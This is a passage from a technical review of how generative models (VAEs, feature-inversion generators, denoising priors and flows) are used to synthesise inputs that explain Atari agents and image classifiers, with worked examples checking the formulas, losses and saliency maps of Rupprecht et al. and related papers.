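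$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the three weights are about 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11, and the soft maximum is 3.65. A larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the true maximum of 4, while $\beta = 0$ gives the plain average of 2.33. As with $\alpha$, the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the Q-values. For Q-values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the soft maximum with $\beta = 1$ is 0.25, barely above their average of 0.23. The preprint doesn't give $\beta$ either.

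With this formula, raising a low Q-value gives that action more weight, which can lower the average. In the example, raising the value of "left" slightly lowers the soft maximum, so a search for hopeless states is also weakly pushed towards states where the worst actions look better. A larger $\beta$ largely removes this effect.

Reversing the signs, $T^+(q) = -T^-(-q)$, gives a soft minimum, which is 1.36 in the example. The difference between the soft maximum and soft minimum, $T^\pm$, is 2.28. A large difference means that the agent's Q-values separate a clearly right choice from a clearly wrong one, which is how Rupprecht et al. define a critical state. Their supplement adds $S^+$, the sum of all the Q-values, which is proportional to the return expected after one random action.

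Several of the printed formulas have the wrong sign if the search minimises the energy, as the preprint describes:

| Target | States it is meant to find | Value for (1, 4, 2) | Result of minimising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T^-$ | Even the best action is poor | 3.65 | As intended |
| $T_{left} = -A_{left}$ | "Left" has a high value | −1 | As intended |
| $T^+$ | Even the worst action is good | 1.36 | The opposite |
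| $T^\pm$ | One action is good and another bad | 2.28 | All actions look alike |
| $S^+$ | Actions are good on average | 7 | The opposite |
| $S^-= -S^+$ | Actions are poor on average | −7 | The opposite |

Putting a minus sign in front of the last four fixes them. The error is probably in the notation rather than the experiments, because the preprint describes maximising both the lowest Q-value and the difference between the highest and lowest, and its description of the resulting images matches those aims. Anyone reimplementing the method from the formulas should check the signs, because a search for critical states could otherwise return frames in which the choice of action hardly matters.

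### Why a generated frame can still be invalid

A search over a VAE's codes can return an unrealistic frame. The decoder has 100 inputs, so its outputs form at most a 100-dimensional surface in the 7,056-dimensional space of greyscale frames, which excludes most static. This limit is not enough to make the outputs realistic, because it also applies to a decoder with random weights, and none of that decoder's outputs would look like a game. Realism comes from training, which covers only some codes. The surface also includes the images for codes far from zero, where the decoder is extrapolating.

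The KL penalty in the search discourages such distant codes by comparing the search's distribution with the standard normal rather than with the codes of actual frames. Those codes may not follow a standard normal distribution, and even if they did, that would not guarantee that every decoded frame is valid.

One reason is that the decoder is continuous, whereas games often are not. An enemy, for example, is either present or absent. If one code decodes to a frame with an enemy and another to the same frame without it, the codes on a path between them must decode to intermediate frames, perhaps with a half-transparent enemy. The agent may respond to such a frame in a way that it never would during play. A sharp frame could also be invalid if it showed a combination of positions, oxygen and score that cannot occur under the game's rules.

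### Typical codes

Even under an exact standard normal distribution, closeness to zero is a poor test of whether a code is typical. In 100 dimensions, the density is highest at zero, where it is about $e^{50}$ times the density at a typical code, but there is so little space near zero that a random code almost never lands there. The squared length of a random code is the sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so the length is usually about $\sqrt{100} = 10$, and nearly always between 8 and 12.

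This matters for any search that adjusts a single code and penalises its squared length, since the penalty pulls the code towards a point that training may hardly have covered. Penalising a distribution works better, because a distribution with a mean of 0 and a width of 1 in every dimension incurs no penalty, and samples from it have a typical length of 10. But the advantage disappears if the search ends by decoding only the mean, which may well lie near zero.

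*CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) explains systems in which a neural network estimates costs and a solver then finds the plan with the lowest total cost. In its main example, the network takes a map from the game Warcraft as input and estimates the cost of crossing each square, and the solver finds the lowest-cost route. A counterfactual explanation is a similar map on which a different route is best. Searching over the map's pixels produced an adversarial example, and the paper prints its difference from the original map magnified tenfold.

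CF-OPT searches over VAE codes instead, starting from the code of the original map. It keeps the new map close to the original, requires the new route to win, and adds a penalty on the length of the code:

$$\Omega(z) = \beta\,\big(\lVert z \rVert - \sqrt{n}\big)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of latent dimensions and $\beta$ is now the weight of this penalty. It is lowest on a sphere at the typical distance from zero. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues report that this worked better than penalising $\lVert z \rVert^2$.

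Rupprecht et al. add the target to the penalty with a fixed weight, whereas CF-OPT treats the new route as a constraint. While gradient descent changes the code, gradient ascent increases a multiplier on the constraint until the constraint holds. Instead of specifying a new route, the user can also ask for a map on which the old route is worse than the best one by a chosen percentage.

One weakness of the sphere is that unusual codes can lie exactly on it. A code could have a value of 10 in one dimension and 0 in the other 99, although any given dimension of a random code rarely goes beyond 3. CF-OPT's penalty for this code is zero, whereas moving a mean to 10 would add 50 nats to the penalty in the search of Rupprecht et al. The risk of reaching such a code is smaller in CF-OPT than in a search from scratch, because CF-OPT is also designed to stay close to a real map.

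### Holes in the latent space

A code of typical length may still lie in a hole, a region that contains no codes of training frames. Holes can exist because the KL penalty applies to each frame's distribution separately and doesn't require the distributions of all the frames together to cover the standard normal.

With 100 dimensions in use, the gaps can be large. If each training frame has a width of 0.1 in every dimension, and the means are spread like random draws from the standard normal, a code drawn for a frame typically lies about 1 from that frame's mean. A code drawn from the standard normal typically lies about 14 from any given mean, and about 11 from the nearest of 10,000. Almost all random codes would therefore fall well outside the regions on which the decoder trained. In practice a VAE often leaves many of its dimensions unused, which makes the gaps smaller, and a decoder can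 generalise sensibly across some of them. Rupprecht and colleagues write that decoding random codes approximates the distribution of game states, but a KL term does not guarantee this, so it should be tested for each generator.

A very small KL weight would make holes more likely, but whether their weight of 0.0001 is very small depends on how one measures the reconstruction error. At this weight, a KL penalty of 100 nats adds only 0.01 to the training loss. If the loss added up the squared errors of all 7,056 pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of about 0.001 per pixel, less than one shade of grey, would add just as much. The KL penalty would then hardly matter.

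But the preprint weights the pixels by their importance to the agent, and the weights add up to 1, so the error is a weighted average. An extra 0.01 then corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 on the heavily weighted pixels, or about 25 shades of grey, so on this reading the penalty is far from negligible.

It could still leave the distributions narrow. The formula for the best width in the search also applies to training, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. If moving a code by one unit in some dimension changes the important pixels by about 0.1, the average squared error rises by 0.01, so $c = 0.02$ and the best width is about 0.07. Dimensions that affect the image less would get wider distributions.

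Raising $\lambda$ would widen the distributions and make them overlap more, but the codes would carry less information about each frame. The decoder would therefore tend to average similar frames and could lose a small object such as the ball in Pong. So a generator that reconstructs every frame perfectly may be worse for searching than one that makes small errors.

### Measuring distance through the decoder

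In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a search go around holes in the data. They built a toy dataset on a gently curved surface in three dimensions, with a hole in the middle, and trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on it. They then searched for changes that would flip a classifier's answer. Ordinary gradient descent over the latent codes went straight across the hole, because neither the classifier nor the usual measure of distance between codes accounts for it.

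Their solution is to measure a step by its effect on the decoder's output. Let $m(z)$ be the decoder's average output for a code and $v(z)$ its uncertainty about each output value. If $J_m$ and $J_v$ are the matrices of their derivatives, the squared length of a small step $dz$ is $dz^\top M(z)\,dz$, where

$$M(z) = J_m(z)^\top J_m(z) + J_v(z)^\top J_v(z).$$

A rule like this, where the length of a step depends on where it is taken, is a Riemannian metric. Pegios and colleagues make the uncertainty small near the codes of training data and have it grow rapidly away from them. A step into a hole then counts as very long, even if the codes at its two ends are numerically close.

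The search multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $M$ before each step. If $M$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, a gradient of $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1, 0.01)$, and the search moves almost entirely in the first dimension. The paths no longer depend on how a particular VAE happens to arrange its codes, since a stretched or bent version of the same latent space would give the same path through the data. A further variant also accounts for how quickly the classifier's internal features change.

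In the toy example, the paths avoided the hole. Pegios et al. also tested the method on census records, where the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. After 150 steps, ordinary gradient descent had flipped the prediction in 99% of cases and the Riemannian versions in 97%, but the records produced by ordinary gradient descent lay an average of 0.41 from the nearest training record, compared with 0.05 for the Riemannian versions. The Riemannian search was slower at first and had flipped only about 70% of predictions after 50 steps. When both searches had additional constraints to keep the changes faithful to the original record, the distances were 0.14 and 0.09, so simpler constraints provide much of the benefit.

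Each of these records has only 13 features. For the Atari generator, building $M$ one column at a time would take 100 derivative passes through the decoder at every step, which is slower but feasible. A harder problem is that this metric penalises every unfamiliar region. The search may avoid a dangerous but possible state because the training frames contained nothing like it, and such states are among the most useful to find.

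## Losses that decide which details survive

Plain pixel error gives too little weight to small but important details, such as the ball in Pong. If the ball covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, it accounts for 0.06% of an evenly weighted reconstruction loss. A decoder that leaves it out can still score almost perfectly, even though no agent can play Pong without seeing the ball.

The KL penalty may even favour leaving the ball out. Roughly speaking, a detail survives only if omitting it adds more to the loss than encoding it. Suppose the ball is white on a black background and the loss averages the squared error over all pixels. Omitting the ball then adds 4/7,056, or about 0.00057, to the loss. Encoding which of 7,056 positions it occupies takes about $\ln 7{,}056 \approx 8.9$ nats, which adds 0.00089 at the KL weight of 0.0001 that Rupprecht and colleagues use. Training would therefore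 favour reconstructing the court without the ball.

Researchers have used three losses to penalise the omission of important details more heavily. A deep-feature loss compares the original and the reconstruction using a trained network's features instead of pixels. The gradient-weighted reconstruction loss compares pixels, but weights each pixel's error by how strongly that pixel affects the agent. The agent perception loss compares the agent's outputs for the two images.

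### Comparing images by their features

Pixel error also penalises small displacements too heavily. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives the example of black and white stripes. If a reconstruction shifts perfect stripes by one stripe width, every pixel is completely wrong. A plain grey image is only half wrong at every pixel, so it gets a better score. A decoder without the stripes' exact position therefore scores best by outputting grey, which is one reason VAE images tend to be blurry.

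Their remedy passes both images through a second network $C$, the comparator, and measures the difference between its features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{feat} = \lVert C(\hat{s}) - C(s) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $s$ is the original and $\hat{s}$ the reconstruction. The features of a convolutional network change little when a detail moves slightly, but they change a lot when a sharp edge or a texture disappears.

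This loss is not enough by itself, because many unnatural images have the same features as a given photograph. Training on it alone typically produces fine-grained artefacts, for much the same reason that unconstrained search produces images that look like static. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore added a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. They also kept a pixel-error term in the loss, which made training more stable.

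In one experiment, autoencoders were trained on small photographs. With plain squared error, the reconstruction error was 15.3% of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. With a loss that used features from AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the error rose to 21.5%, but the pictures looked sharper. The codes also carried more information about what was in the photographs. A simple classifier given only the codes was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% for codes trained with squared error. The AlexNet loss also improved a VAE, whose random samples had been very blurry with squared error.

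The choice of comparator determines which details the generator preserves. Using AlexNet as the comparator tended to corrupt fine details such as flower petals and a ship's sails, perhaps because AlexNet's first layer moves across the image in steps of four pixels. Another comparator had learned to be insensitive to colour changes, and the autoencoder trained with it did not reproduce colours exactly.

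Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested how well such comparisons match human judgement. They collected 484,000 judgements, most of them from a task in which people saw a small patch of an image and chose which of two distorted versions was closer to it. Their own measure, LPIPS, uses several layers of a network. At each position in layer $l$, it scales the feature vector to length 1, giving $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$, and then computes

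$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0hw}) \big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ contains one weight per feature, which can be fitted to the human judgements.

Even without this fitting, the features of three image classifiers matched people's judgements 67% to 69% of the time. Pixel error matched them 63.2% of the time, and SSIM, a popular hand-designed measure, did no better. Chance would give 50%, and people agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so the improvement is larger than it may look. Networks with random weights were hardly better than pixel error, so the advantage came mostly from training.

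A generator whose images look right to people may still omit details that an agent needs. Training a network on photographs does not make it especially sensitive to a four-pixel ball. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore derive both of their losses from the agent they want to explain.

### Weighting pixels by the agent's gradient

Let $G_i(s)$ be the signal that reaches pixel $i$ when one traces the agent's output back to the frame. The gradient-weighted reconstruction loss is

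$$\mathcal{L}_p(s) = \sum_i \frac{|G_i(s)|}{\sum_j |G_j(s)|}\,(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2.$$

The formula in the preprint sums the squared error over all the pixels before applying the weights. Taken literally, this would just give the unweighted error, because the weights sum to 1. The text clearly describes weighting each pixel separately, so Rupprecht and colleagues presumably ran the version above.

If 30% of the agent's gradient fell on the ball (an invented figure), the ball's share of the loss would rise from 0.06% to 30%, about 530-fold. The actual increase would be smaller, because Rupprecht et al. blur the map by averaging over squares of 5 by 5 pixels. This would spread the weight of a 2 by 2 pixel ball over an area of 6 by 6 pixels, leaving 4.8% of the loss on the ball's own four pixels. That is still an 85-fold increase, and omitting the ball would now add about 50 times as much to the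 total loss as encoding its position.

The blur also lets the loss penalise a misplaced ball close to the real one. Without it, the pixels next to the real ball might have no weight, and the decoder could paint a second ball there without any penalty. However, the weights come from the real frame, so a second ball on the far side of the court could still add almost nothing to the loss.

For a DQN, the map is based only on the highest Q-value. An enemy on the left might make "left" a terrible move without affecting the value of "up", the best move. The enemy would then get no weight, even though it matters to the agent's assessment of the situation.

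### Matching the agent's outputs

The agent perception loss can catch both errors, because it runs the agent on the reconstruction and compares all the outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_a(s) = \lVert A(s) - A(\hat{s}) \rVert_2^2.$$

The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_a(s) + 0.0001\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

If the Q-values are (1, 4, 2) for the real frame and (1, 3, 2.5) for its reconstruction, the squared differences add up to 1.25 and contribute 0.00125 to the loss after weighting. An error of about nine shades of grey on the heavily weighted pixels would contribute as much. By itself, this term would preserve the ball in Pong only if removing the ball moved the Q-values by a distance of about 0.94 or more. The effect of this weight, like that of $\alpha$ in the search, depends on the scale of the Q-values, but Rupprecht and colleagues use the same weight for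 every game.

The pixel loss is needed to keep the reconstruction close to the real frame, because matching the agent's outputs is not enough to produce a realistic one. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, and a great many images, some of them visual noise, lead to the same outputs.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a world model, a network that predicts what a controller steering from camera images will see next. It combines two losses to preserve the details that affect the controller's actions. The method covers one patch of the image at a time to find the pixels that affect the controller, and the first loss gives those pixels a high weight and the background a low one. The second loss penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the real and reconstructed images.

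### Agents playing from reconstructions

To test whether their losses preserve what an agent needs, Rupprecht and colleagues had agents choose each action from the VAE's reconstruction of the frame instead of the real frame. If the reconstructions contained everything the agent used, it would score as well as it did with the real frames. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
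|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions, plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructions, gradient weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions, full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, where the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, an agent that normally wins comfortably loses by 8 points with the plain VAE. Gradient weighting recovers about half of the lost score, and adding the agent perception loss recovers the rest. Rupprecht et al. explain that the ball is too small for the plain VAE to reconstruct, which is consistent with these scores.

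In Atlantis, most of the improvement came with the agent perception loss. The agent scored one point more on reconstructions than on real frames, presumably by chance. Without a measure of how much the 20 runs varied, it is hard to know whether the smaller differences in the table, such as the two or three points that each new loss adds in Q*bert, are also due to chance.

Q*bert is the clearest failure. Even with the full loss, the agent gets less than half of its normal score, and the two new losses together recover only 5 of the 38 points lost with the plain VAE. The preprint does not explain why. The reconstructions lack something the agent needs, and synthesised Q*bert frames probably lack it too, so its absence there is weak evidence about the agent.

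There is also no result for the agent perception loss without gradient weighting, so it is unclear whether the loss works almost as well alone or only in combination with the weighting. Three games are a small sample, given that Rupprecht et al. present generated images for about 50.

An agent that misjudges a few frames soon reaches situations it would normally avoid, so the test requires the VAE to reconstruct frames unlike most of its training data. But the test only covers codes produced by encoding real frames. The search for states of interest can choose other codes, and a high score doesn't guarantee that those decode to valid frames.

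A more serious concern is that the agent perception loss trains the decoder on almost exactly what the test measures. Faint speckle can change a network's output considerably, so the decoder might learn to add speckle that produces the right Q-values even where the ball is blurred or missing. The agent would then play well from an image that would mislead a person. Gradient weighting makes this less likely in Pong because it penalises a missing ball directly. Letting a second, separately trained agent play from the same reconstructions would be a good check. It should do well if the ball is there, but speckle tailored to the first agent would probably help it less.

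### Preserving a classifier's decision

*Explaining in Style* (2021) applies the idea of matching outputs to image classifiers. Its method, StylEx, trains a version of StyleGAN2, a generator that learns by competing with a discriminator. An encoder turns each photograph into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from that code and the classifier's output $C(x)$. The reconstruction loss combines pixel error, LPIPS and the difference between the codes of the two images. StylEx then adds a classifier loss,

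$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big],$$

where $x'$ is the reconstruction. If a classifier gives a leaf a 90% probability of being sick and its reconstruction only 60%, this loss is about 0.31 nats. Probabilities always have the same scale, so a weight that suits one classifier is more likely to suit another, which is not true of Q-values.

After training, StylEx searches for generator settings that strongly affect the classifier, such as one that changes the shape of a cat's pupils. The researchers measured how often changing up to ten of these settings flipped the classifier's decision, using 1,000 images per classifier. They compared the full method with a generator trained without any information from the classifier.

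| Classifier | Decisions flipped, ordinary generator | Decisions flipped, StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Apparent age of a face | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Apparent gender of a face | 82.7% | 83.2% |

The ordinary generator turned every retina into a healthy one. Signs of retinal disease can be tiny, like the ball in Pong, and searching that generator's outputs could not have found them. With faces, the classifier's information made almost no difference, probably because any good face generator has to reproduce wrinkles and hair anyway.

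This is the strongest evidence that a generator sometimes has to be trained with the network it is meant to explain. The classifier loss may not be solely responsible, because the ordinary generator also lacked the classifier's output as an input. Hidden speckle could in principle also cause a high flip rate, but the discriminator should make that harder by rejecting images that do not look like photographs.

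### Weighting a world model by its policy

Some agents learn a world model and practise inside it, so they need fewer attempts in the real environment. Pixel error causes the same problem for these agents on a larger scale. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) demonstrated this with a simulated cheetah that learns to run in front of a grid of coloured squares. The colours depended only on the cheetah's last action and the time, so they were entirely predictable but useless for running. DreamerV3, a leading agent of this kind, reproduced the background accurately, but the cheetah became indistinct or sometimes disappeared into it.

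Policy-Shaped Prediction weights the error at each pixel by the gradient of the agent's policy. The raw gradient is noisy, so a separate network divides the image into objects, and every pixel gets the average weight of its object. For a submarine of 50 pixels with a gradient of 1 on five of them and 0 on the rest, each pixel would get a weight of 0.1, which keeps the submarine whole. After rescaling these weights $W_i$ to average 1, the method mixes them with an even weighting:

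$$W_i'' = 0.9\,W_i' + 0.1.$$

An object that doesn't affect the policy therefore keeps a tenth of its ordinary weight. This matters at the start of training, when the policy is poor and its gradient is essentially random. If the world model learned only what a bad policy responds to, the policy might never improve. Rupprecht and colleagues didn't have this problem because their agents had finished training before the generator started.

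One more component of the method discourages the image encoder from recording the agent's previous action, since the world model receives that action anyway. Hutson et al. tested the components separately with three training runs each.

| Version | Score, ordinary background | Score, distracting background |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 |
| Raw gradient weighting only | 418 | 379 |
| Weighting averaged over objects | 654 | 231 |
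| Previous-action component only | 674 | 324 |
| Complete method | 712 | 383 |

Raw gradient weighting more than doubled the score with the distracting background. It seemed to lower the score with the ordinary background, but the DreamerV3 runs varied so much in that case that the drop may be due to chance. Hutson and colleagues suggest that a policy trained with an unchanging background is not trained to handle changes in it, so the policy's gradient on the background can be large and meaningless. Many Atari games have unchanging backgrounds, and the same could happen in the maps of Rupprecht and colleagues.

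Based on the table, gradient weighting contributes less than the method's name suggests. The previous-action component without any weighting worked nearly as well as the complete method, whose advantage is modest given only three runs.

Two world-model methods address the problem without weighting individual pixels. *DRILL* (2026) multiplies the error of a whole predicted frame by a weight that depends on how often the agent reaches that state in imagined play, how much better or worse than average the chosen action is, and how certain the world model is about the state. This directs training towards important moments, but within each frame, the ball in Pong would still account for 0.06% of the error. *TaskSense* (2026) learns an attention map and filters each image before it reaches the encoder. This saves capacity for what matters to the task. For explanation, filtering would be riskier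 than reweighting the loss, because the generator could not recover anything the filter removed.

### How much the map depends on the agent

Rupprecht and colleagues compute their maps with guided backpropagation, a variant of the ordinary gradient that produces cleaner pictures. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU neuron only if the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation also sets the signal to zero if it is negative.

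Guided backpropagation can mislead. Suppose a pixel feeds two active neurons, one of which adds three times its activation to the output while the other subtracts three times its activation. The effects cancel, so the ordinary gradient is 0, but guided backpropagation drops the negative signal and gives 3. If the pixel fed only the second neuron, the ordinary gradient would be −3, but guided backpropagation would give 0. An enemy that only lowers the agent's Q-value, as enemies often do, could therefore disappear from the map. However, the maps that Rupprecht and colleagues show for eight random Seaquest frames do highlight nearby enemies, along with the player's submarine.

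But the maps might look like this for any network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what a network has learned should then change completely. The ordinary gradient did change, but guided backpropagation produced practically the same map even after all the learned weights had been replaced. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

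In another test, Adebayo et al. trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and someone who saw only that map might well have found it convincing.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result was partly due to the images. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and so may the map of a random network. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the network trained on this task, but both photographs for a random network. Its maps can therefore depend on what a network has learned,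 at least when the image contains something the network should ignore.

Atari frames often resemble the handwritten digits more than the paired photographs, because a typical frame has a few small objects on a plain background and most of them matter. An edge detector would also highlight the submarine and the enemies in Seaquest, so the maps are weak evidence that the agent relies on those objects. Rupprecht et al. report reasonable images even for Montezuma's Revenge, a game their agent never learned to play properly. One would expect this if the maps mostly marked edges, although a simple game might be easy to reconstruct with any weighting.

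Two experiments could show whether the weighting works because it identifies what this agent uses or because it protects small, sharp objects in general. One would recompute the maps with random weights in the agent. The other would train the generator with an edge detector's output in place of the map and let the agent play from the reconstructions. If the Pong score stayed the same, the protection of small, sharp objects would explain why the weighting works.

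Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge the criticism, citing Adebayo and colleagues, but say they use the map only to focus the reconstruction on certain regions, not to explain the agent's behaviour. This is a good answer where the map highlights too much. The generator then uses a little capacity to draw some unimportant details sharply, and the search still queries the agent directly. A map that behaves like an edge detector may even be safer than a more faithful one, because it helps preserve objects whether or not the agent responds to them.

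### What the map leaves out

The answer is less convincing where the map highlights too little, since anything without weight is likely to be blurred. One possible cause is saturation. Suppose part of an agent detects enemies by computing $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - e)$, where $e$ is the amount of evidence for an enemy. The result is 0 without evidence and stays at 1 once $e$ reaches 1. For an obvious enemy with $e = 3$, slightly changing $e$ has no effect, so the gradient and guided backpropagation both give 0. The most obvious enemies could therefore get the least weight, even though erasing one would change the result from 1 to 0.

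The agent perception loss helps here because it compares the agent's outputs after the enemy has actually disappeared, but its weight is only 0.001, so it may not preserve every such detail. Integrated gradients is an alternative that averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies by the total change. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the result is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1$, the correct effect. Hutson and colleagues found this too slow to use while an agent was learning, but once the agent stops changing, each frame needs only one map. With 50 steps per path, 10,000 frames would take 500,000 gradient computations, a small addition to the 20 million frames that the generator processes during its 2,000 passes through the data. The maps would still need checking, because Adebayo and colleagues found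 that integrated gradients also preserved the visible outline of the input after they randomised the network.

Even a perfect map causes a problem when the agent ignores something a person would consider important. If a driving agent doesn't respond to pedestrians at all, its gradient on them is zero and erasing them doesn't change its outputs, so neither loss trains the generator to draw them. A researcher who searches for dangerous situations would then find no pedestrians in the images and conclude that the agent doesn't recognise the danger. The conclusion would be correct, but the pedestrians would have been missing no matter what the researcher searched for. If they were missing because of saturation, or because the training frames contained too few of them, the images would look the same and the conclusion would be wrong.

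A minimum weight for every pixel, as in Policy-Shaped Prediction, would preserve large objects that the agent ignores, but not necessarily small ones. An ignored ball in Pong would have a tenth of its original share of the loss, which was already too small to preserve it. A simple check is to encode real frames that contain pedestrians and see whether the pedestrians appear in the reconstructions. If they don't, their absence from the synthesised images is not evidence about how the agent treats them.

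## Other generators used as priors

The VAE that Rupprecht and colleagues trained covers a single game and can blur important details. Researchers who study image classifiers have mostly used larger generators, which produce sharper and more varied pictures. These generators differ in which images they rule out, how the target network's gradient reaches their codes, and how much of the final picture comes from the generator rather than the target network.

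### Inverting a classifier's features

In the deep generator network method of Nguyen and colleagues, the latent code is a list of features from an image classifier called CaffeNet. Its sixth layer, fc6, outputs 4,096 numbers for each photograph, and Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained a generator $g$ to rebuild the photograph from them. To explain a neuron, one searches for the features whose picture activates it most:

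$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \; \big( h(\theta, g(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert \big).$$

The second term is an L2 penalty, which keeps the code's norm small. A small weight, $\lambda = 0.005$, worked best. The search also clips every entry of the code to between zero and three standard deviations, a range that Nguyen et al. measured on real photographs. The lower limit is zero because fc6 ends in a ReLU and never outputs a negative number. Clipping improved the pictures substantially, but it treats each feature separately, so it allows a code with the features for fur and for wheels both near their upper limits, even if no photograph had ever produced it.

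Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that invert four layers. Codes from the two convolutional layers typically gave repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers such as fc6 gave coherent objects. They attribute the repetition to each number in a convolutional code describing one small patch of the image. If a beak raises the activation for "robin", the search can raise it further by adding another beak in the next patch, and no part of the code determines how many robins the picture contains. Each number in an fc6 code depends on the whole image, so it can represent the count, position or size of objects. Convolutional codes are also much longer, which may make them harder to search.

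Convolutional codes allow far more accurate reconstructions than fc6 codes do, so this is another case where a generator that reconstructs images more accurately works less well in a search.

The same generator produced its best pictures for CaffeNet itself, worse ones for the 22-layer GoogLeNet and the worst for a 50-layer ResNet. Either the generator fits CaffeNet's features too closely, or the gradient deteriorates as it passes through more layers. In either case, a difference between two networks' pictures may not reflect a difference in what the networks learned.

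Nguyen et al. also favoured plausibility when choosing settings. They tried random combinations of penalty weight, step size and number of steps, and kept the ones that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly the neuron responded to it.

### Learning a prior over codes

Unlike a VAE, the fc6 generator was trained without a KL penalty, so there is no obvious way to draw a typical code at random or check whether a given code is typical. The L2 penalty amounts to assuming a Gaussian centred on zero, which poorly describes features that are never negative.

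One symptom was a lack of variety. From different random starting points, the search for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, kept returning a close-up of a single plant on a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, therefore learned a prior from data. They used a denoising autoencoder, a network $R$ trained to recover a clean code from a noisy one. Each step of the search is then

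$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon_1 \big(R(z_t) - z_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(c \mid g(z_t))}{\partial z_t} + \text{noise},$$

where $p(c \mid g(z))$ is the probability that the target network gives to class $c$. The noise helps the search move on from one picture to another.

The denoiser's correction points towards more probable codes. If the training noise is Gaussian with small variance $\sigma^2$, then $(R(z) - z)/\sigma^2$ approximates the gradient of $\log p(z)$. Suppose one entry of the code is always close to 1 or 7 for real photographs, and the search has reached 5. The L2 penalty pulls the entry down, further into the gap between 1 and 7, while a good denoiser pulls it up towards 7.

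A separate seven-layer denoiser hardly improved the pictures, but using the generator and CaffeNet together as the denoiser did improve them. The generator turns the code into a picture, and CaffeNet turns the picture back into a code. If the first code is unrealistic, the generator may still map it to a realistic picture, which gives a more realistic second code. The best pictures came from a version trained without any added noise, so the formula for the gradient only loosely justifies that version.

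This search found more of the things a neuron responds to. For a hidden neuron that earlier researchers had called a face detector, it produced human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. But the pictures are not a fair sample of what activates the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues set $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ separately because that worked better in practice, whereas an exact sampler would fix their ratio. The share of pictures that show dogs, for example, may therefore differ from the share among real photographs that activate the neuron. With a large $\epsilon_1$, the pictures also drifted from the requested class towards generic photographs.

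The learned prior did not completely prevent fooling images. Some searches still ended in unrecognisable pictures with high-scoring captions when the target was an image-captioning network. Pictures of people and giraffes also came out badly, and neither was a category in the generator's training data.

### Flows

A normalising flow is a generator built from invertible steps, so every image has exactly one code, and decoding that code returns the original image. A flow trained on Pong frames could not lose the ball when encoding and decoding a frame. A flow also gives the exact likelihood of an image under the model, whereas a VAE gives only a lower bound.

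A flow's code needs as many numbers as the image, which is 7,056 for a greyscale Atari frame. A flow can produce every kind of static, whereas a VAE with 100 latent dimensions cannot produce most kinds. Only the way the flow stretches space keeps the search away from static. Suppose images have just two directions, and real data vary by about 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. A flow could then map a standard normal code $(z_1, z_2)$ to the image $(z_1, 0.01\,z_2)$.

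If the target rises equally in both directions, a search over pixels moves equally in both. A search over codes follows the gradient $(1, 0.01)$, and a step along it moves the image by $(1, 0.0001)$. The flow therefore makes the off-manifold part of the step 10,000 times smaller. A long enough search can still leave the manifold, so it has to stop early or penalise improbable codes.

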